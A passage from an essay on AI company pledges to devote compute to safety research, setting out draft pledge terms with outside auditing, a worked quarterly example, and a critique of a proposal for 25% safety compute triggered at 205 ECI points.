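4. A job counts as safety research if its purpose, recorded before it starts, is to make AI systems safer or to find out how dangerous they are, and if we do not use it to make models more capable. We will report mixed-purpose work separately, name its largest projects and leave it out of the 10%.
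5. Any team may do the research.
6. Safety jobs will have the same priority as other research jobs. Compute counts as provided when a safety job occupies the chip. Reserved chips that stand unused also count, in both the safety total and the R&D total, if no safety job was waiting for them. They may make up at most a tenth of the safety total.
7. We will make up any shortfall in the next quarter, in addition to that quarter's 10%. We will not carry a surplus forward.
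8. An outside auditor will have access to our job records, code and chip inventory. The auditor will check at least 300 safety jobs, drawn at random in proportion to compute, and deduct the share that we mislabelled. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, the auditor will publish the result, any disagreement with us, and whether redactions affected the findings.
9. We will announce any change to these terms at least one quarter before it takes effect, and report under both the old and new terms for a year.

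Of the terms, the moving baseline in point 1 requires the most compute from a growing company. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year (You). If compute grew at that rate, 10% of the fleet at the start of 2027 would be only 0.6% of the fleet at the end of 2028.

A company may hesitate to fix a percentage before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tests this concern in the model of a company dividing its compute, and finds that committing early to a constant share has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is another reason to report mixed-purpose work separately. Naming the largest mixed projects also lets outsiders give credit for useful experiments that the strict rule in point 4 excludes.

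Suppose that in one quarter R&D jobs occupy 1,790 million H100-equivalent-hours, of which the company labels 170 million as safety research. The auditor finds 15 of the 300 sampled jobs mislabelled and deducts 5% from the safety total, leaving 161.5 million. Another 12 million hours were reserved for safety with no job waiting, so they count in both totals. The company has therefore provided 173.5 million of 1,802 million hours for safety, or 9.6%, and owes 6.7 million more in the next quarter.

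Someone could still question the auditor's judgment of particular jobs, and a sample of 300 leaves some sampling error. But the dispute would be over a few million hours, while people arguing about OpenAI's pledge still disagree by a factor of forty.

### A quarter of compute at 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes a higher percentage that depends on how capable AI has become. The share would reach 25% at 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and keep increasing as AI becomes more capable. The ECI combines the results of many AI tests on one scale.

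The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, a range whose midpoint is 25%. The comparison is loose because much of that spending presumably pays for equipment that contains accidents and cools the reactor. The closest equivalent at an AI company is running monitors and safeguard classifiers, so the analogy supports a 25% share for safety broadly defined better than a 25% share for safety research.

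The 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Five ECI points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI can complete, as METR measures it, and ptd assumes that they also double the danger. The 36 points from 169 to 205 would then multiply it by

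*2^(36 ÷ 5) ≈ 147*

That turns $3 billion to $6 billion into $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. Nobody has shown that damage doubles with task length, and one hack is a poor basis for a scale. The result is better read as an example of how to choose a trigger than as a measurement of when danger becomes unacceptable.

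ptd's one-sentence demand also leaves the baseline open. The table below applies it to Larsen and Dean's example company, which now spends 64% of its fleet on capabilities research and 4% on safety research. The first two rows assume that total R&D stays at 68% of the fleet.

| Plan | Safety research, share of fleet | Capabilities research, share of fleet | Cut in capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
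| 25% of R&D compute for safety | 17% | 51% | 20% |
| 25% of the fleet for safety | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown | 11% | 19% | 70% |

ptd calls 25% a middle-ground demand and obviously not enough, compared with plans that limit research compute to under 20%. The table shows why a safety share is a poor substitute for such a limit. The company in the last row has cut capabilities research by far the most, but it would fail a test of 25% of the fleet for safety. It would pass if the baseline were R&D compute, because safety research is 11 of its 30 points of R&D.

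The word "safety" is just as open to interpretation. In the earlier example of one week at a hypothetical lab, a generous count that included human feedback, monitoring and safeguard classifiers already came to 26%, so that lab could claim to meet the 25% pledge without reallocating any compute. Under the strict count in the pledge above, Anthropic would have to raise its safety share of R&D compute roughly fourfold, from about 6% to 25%.

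The advantage of a trigger over a date is that the obligation arrives sooner if AI improves faster. But a trigger at an ECI of 205 comes late. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, only one doubling of task length later, and a company can't usefully quadruple its safety research at once. Raising the share by about half a percentage point for each ECI point, from 6% at 169 to 25% at 205, would give researchers time to prepare projects that can use the chips.

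The trigger also has to apply to models that a company uses internally, since it may run a model for months before outsiders can test it. The company can measure the model's pretraining loss much earlier. This loss shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it would work better as an early warning than as the only trigger.

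The pledge would need one more point to include ptd's proposal. When the auditor finds that any model the company is running, released or not, scores 205 or more on the ECI, the 10% in point 1 would become 25% from the start of the next quarter.
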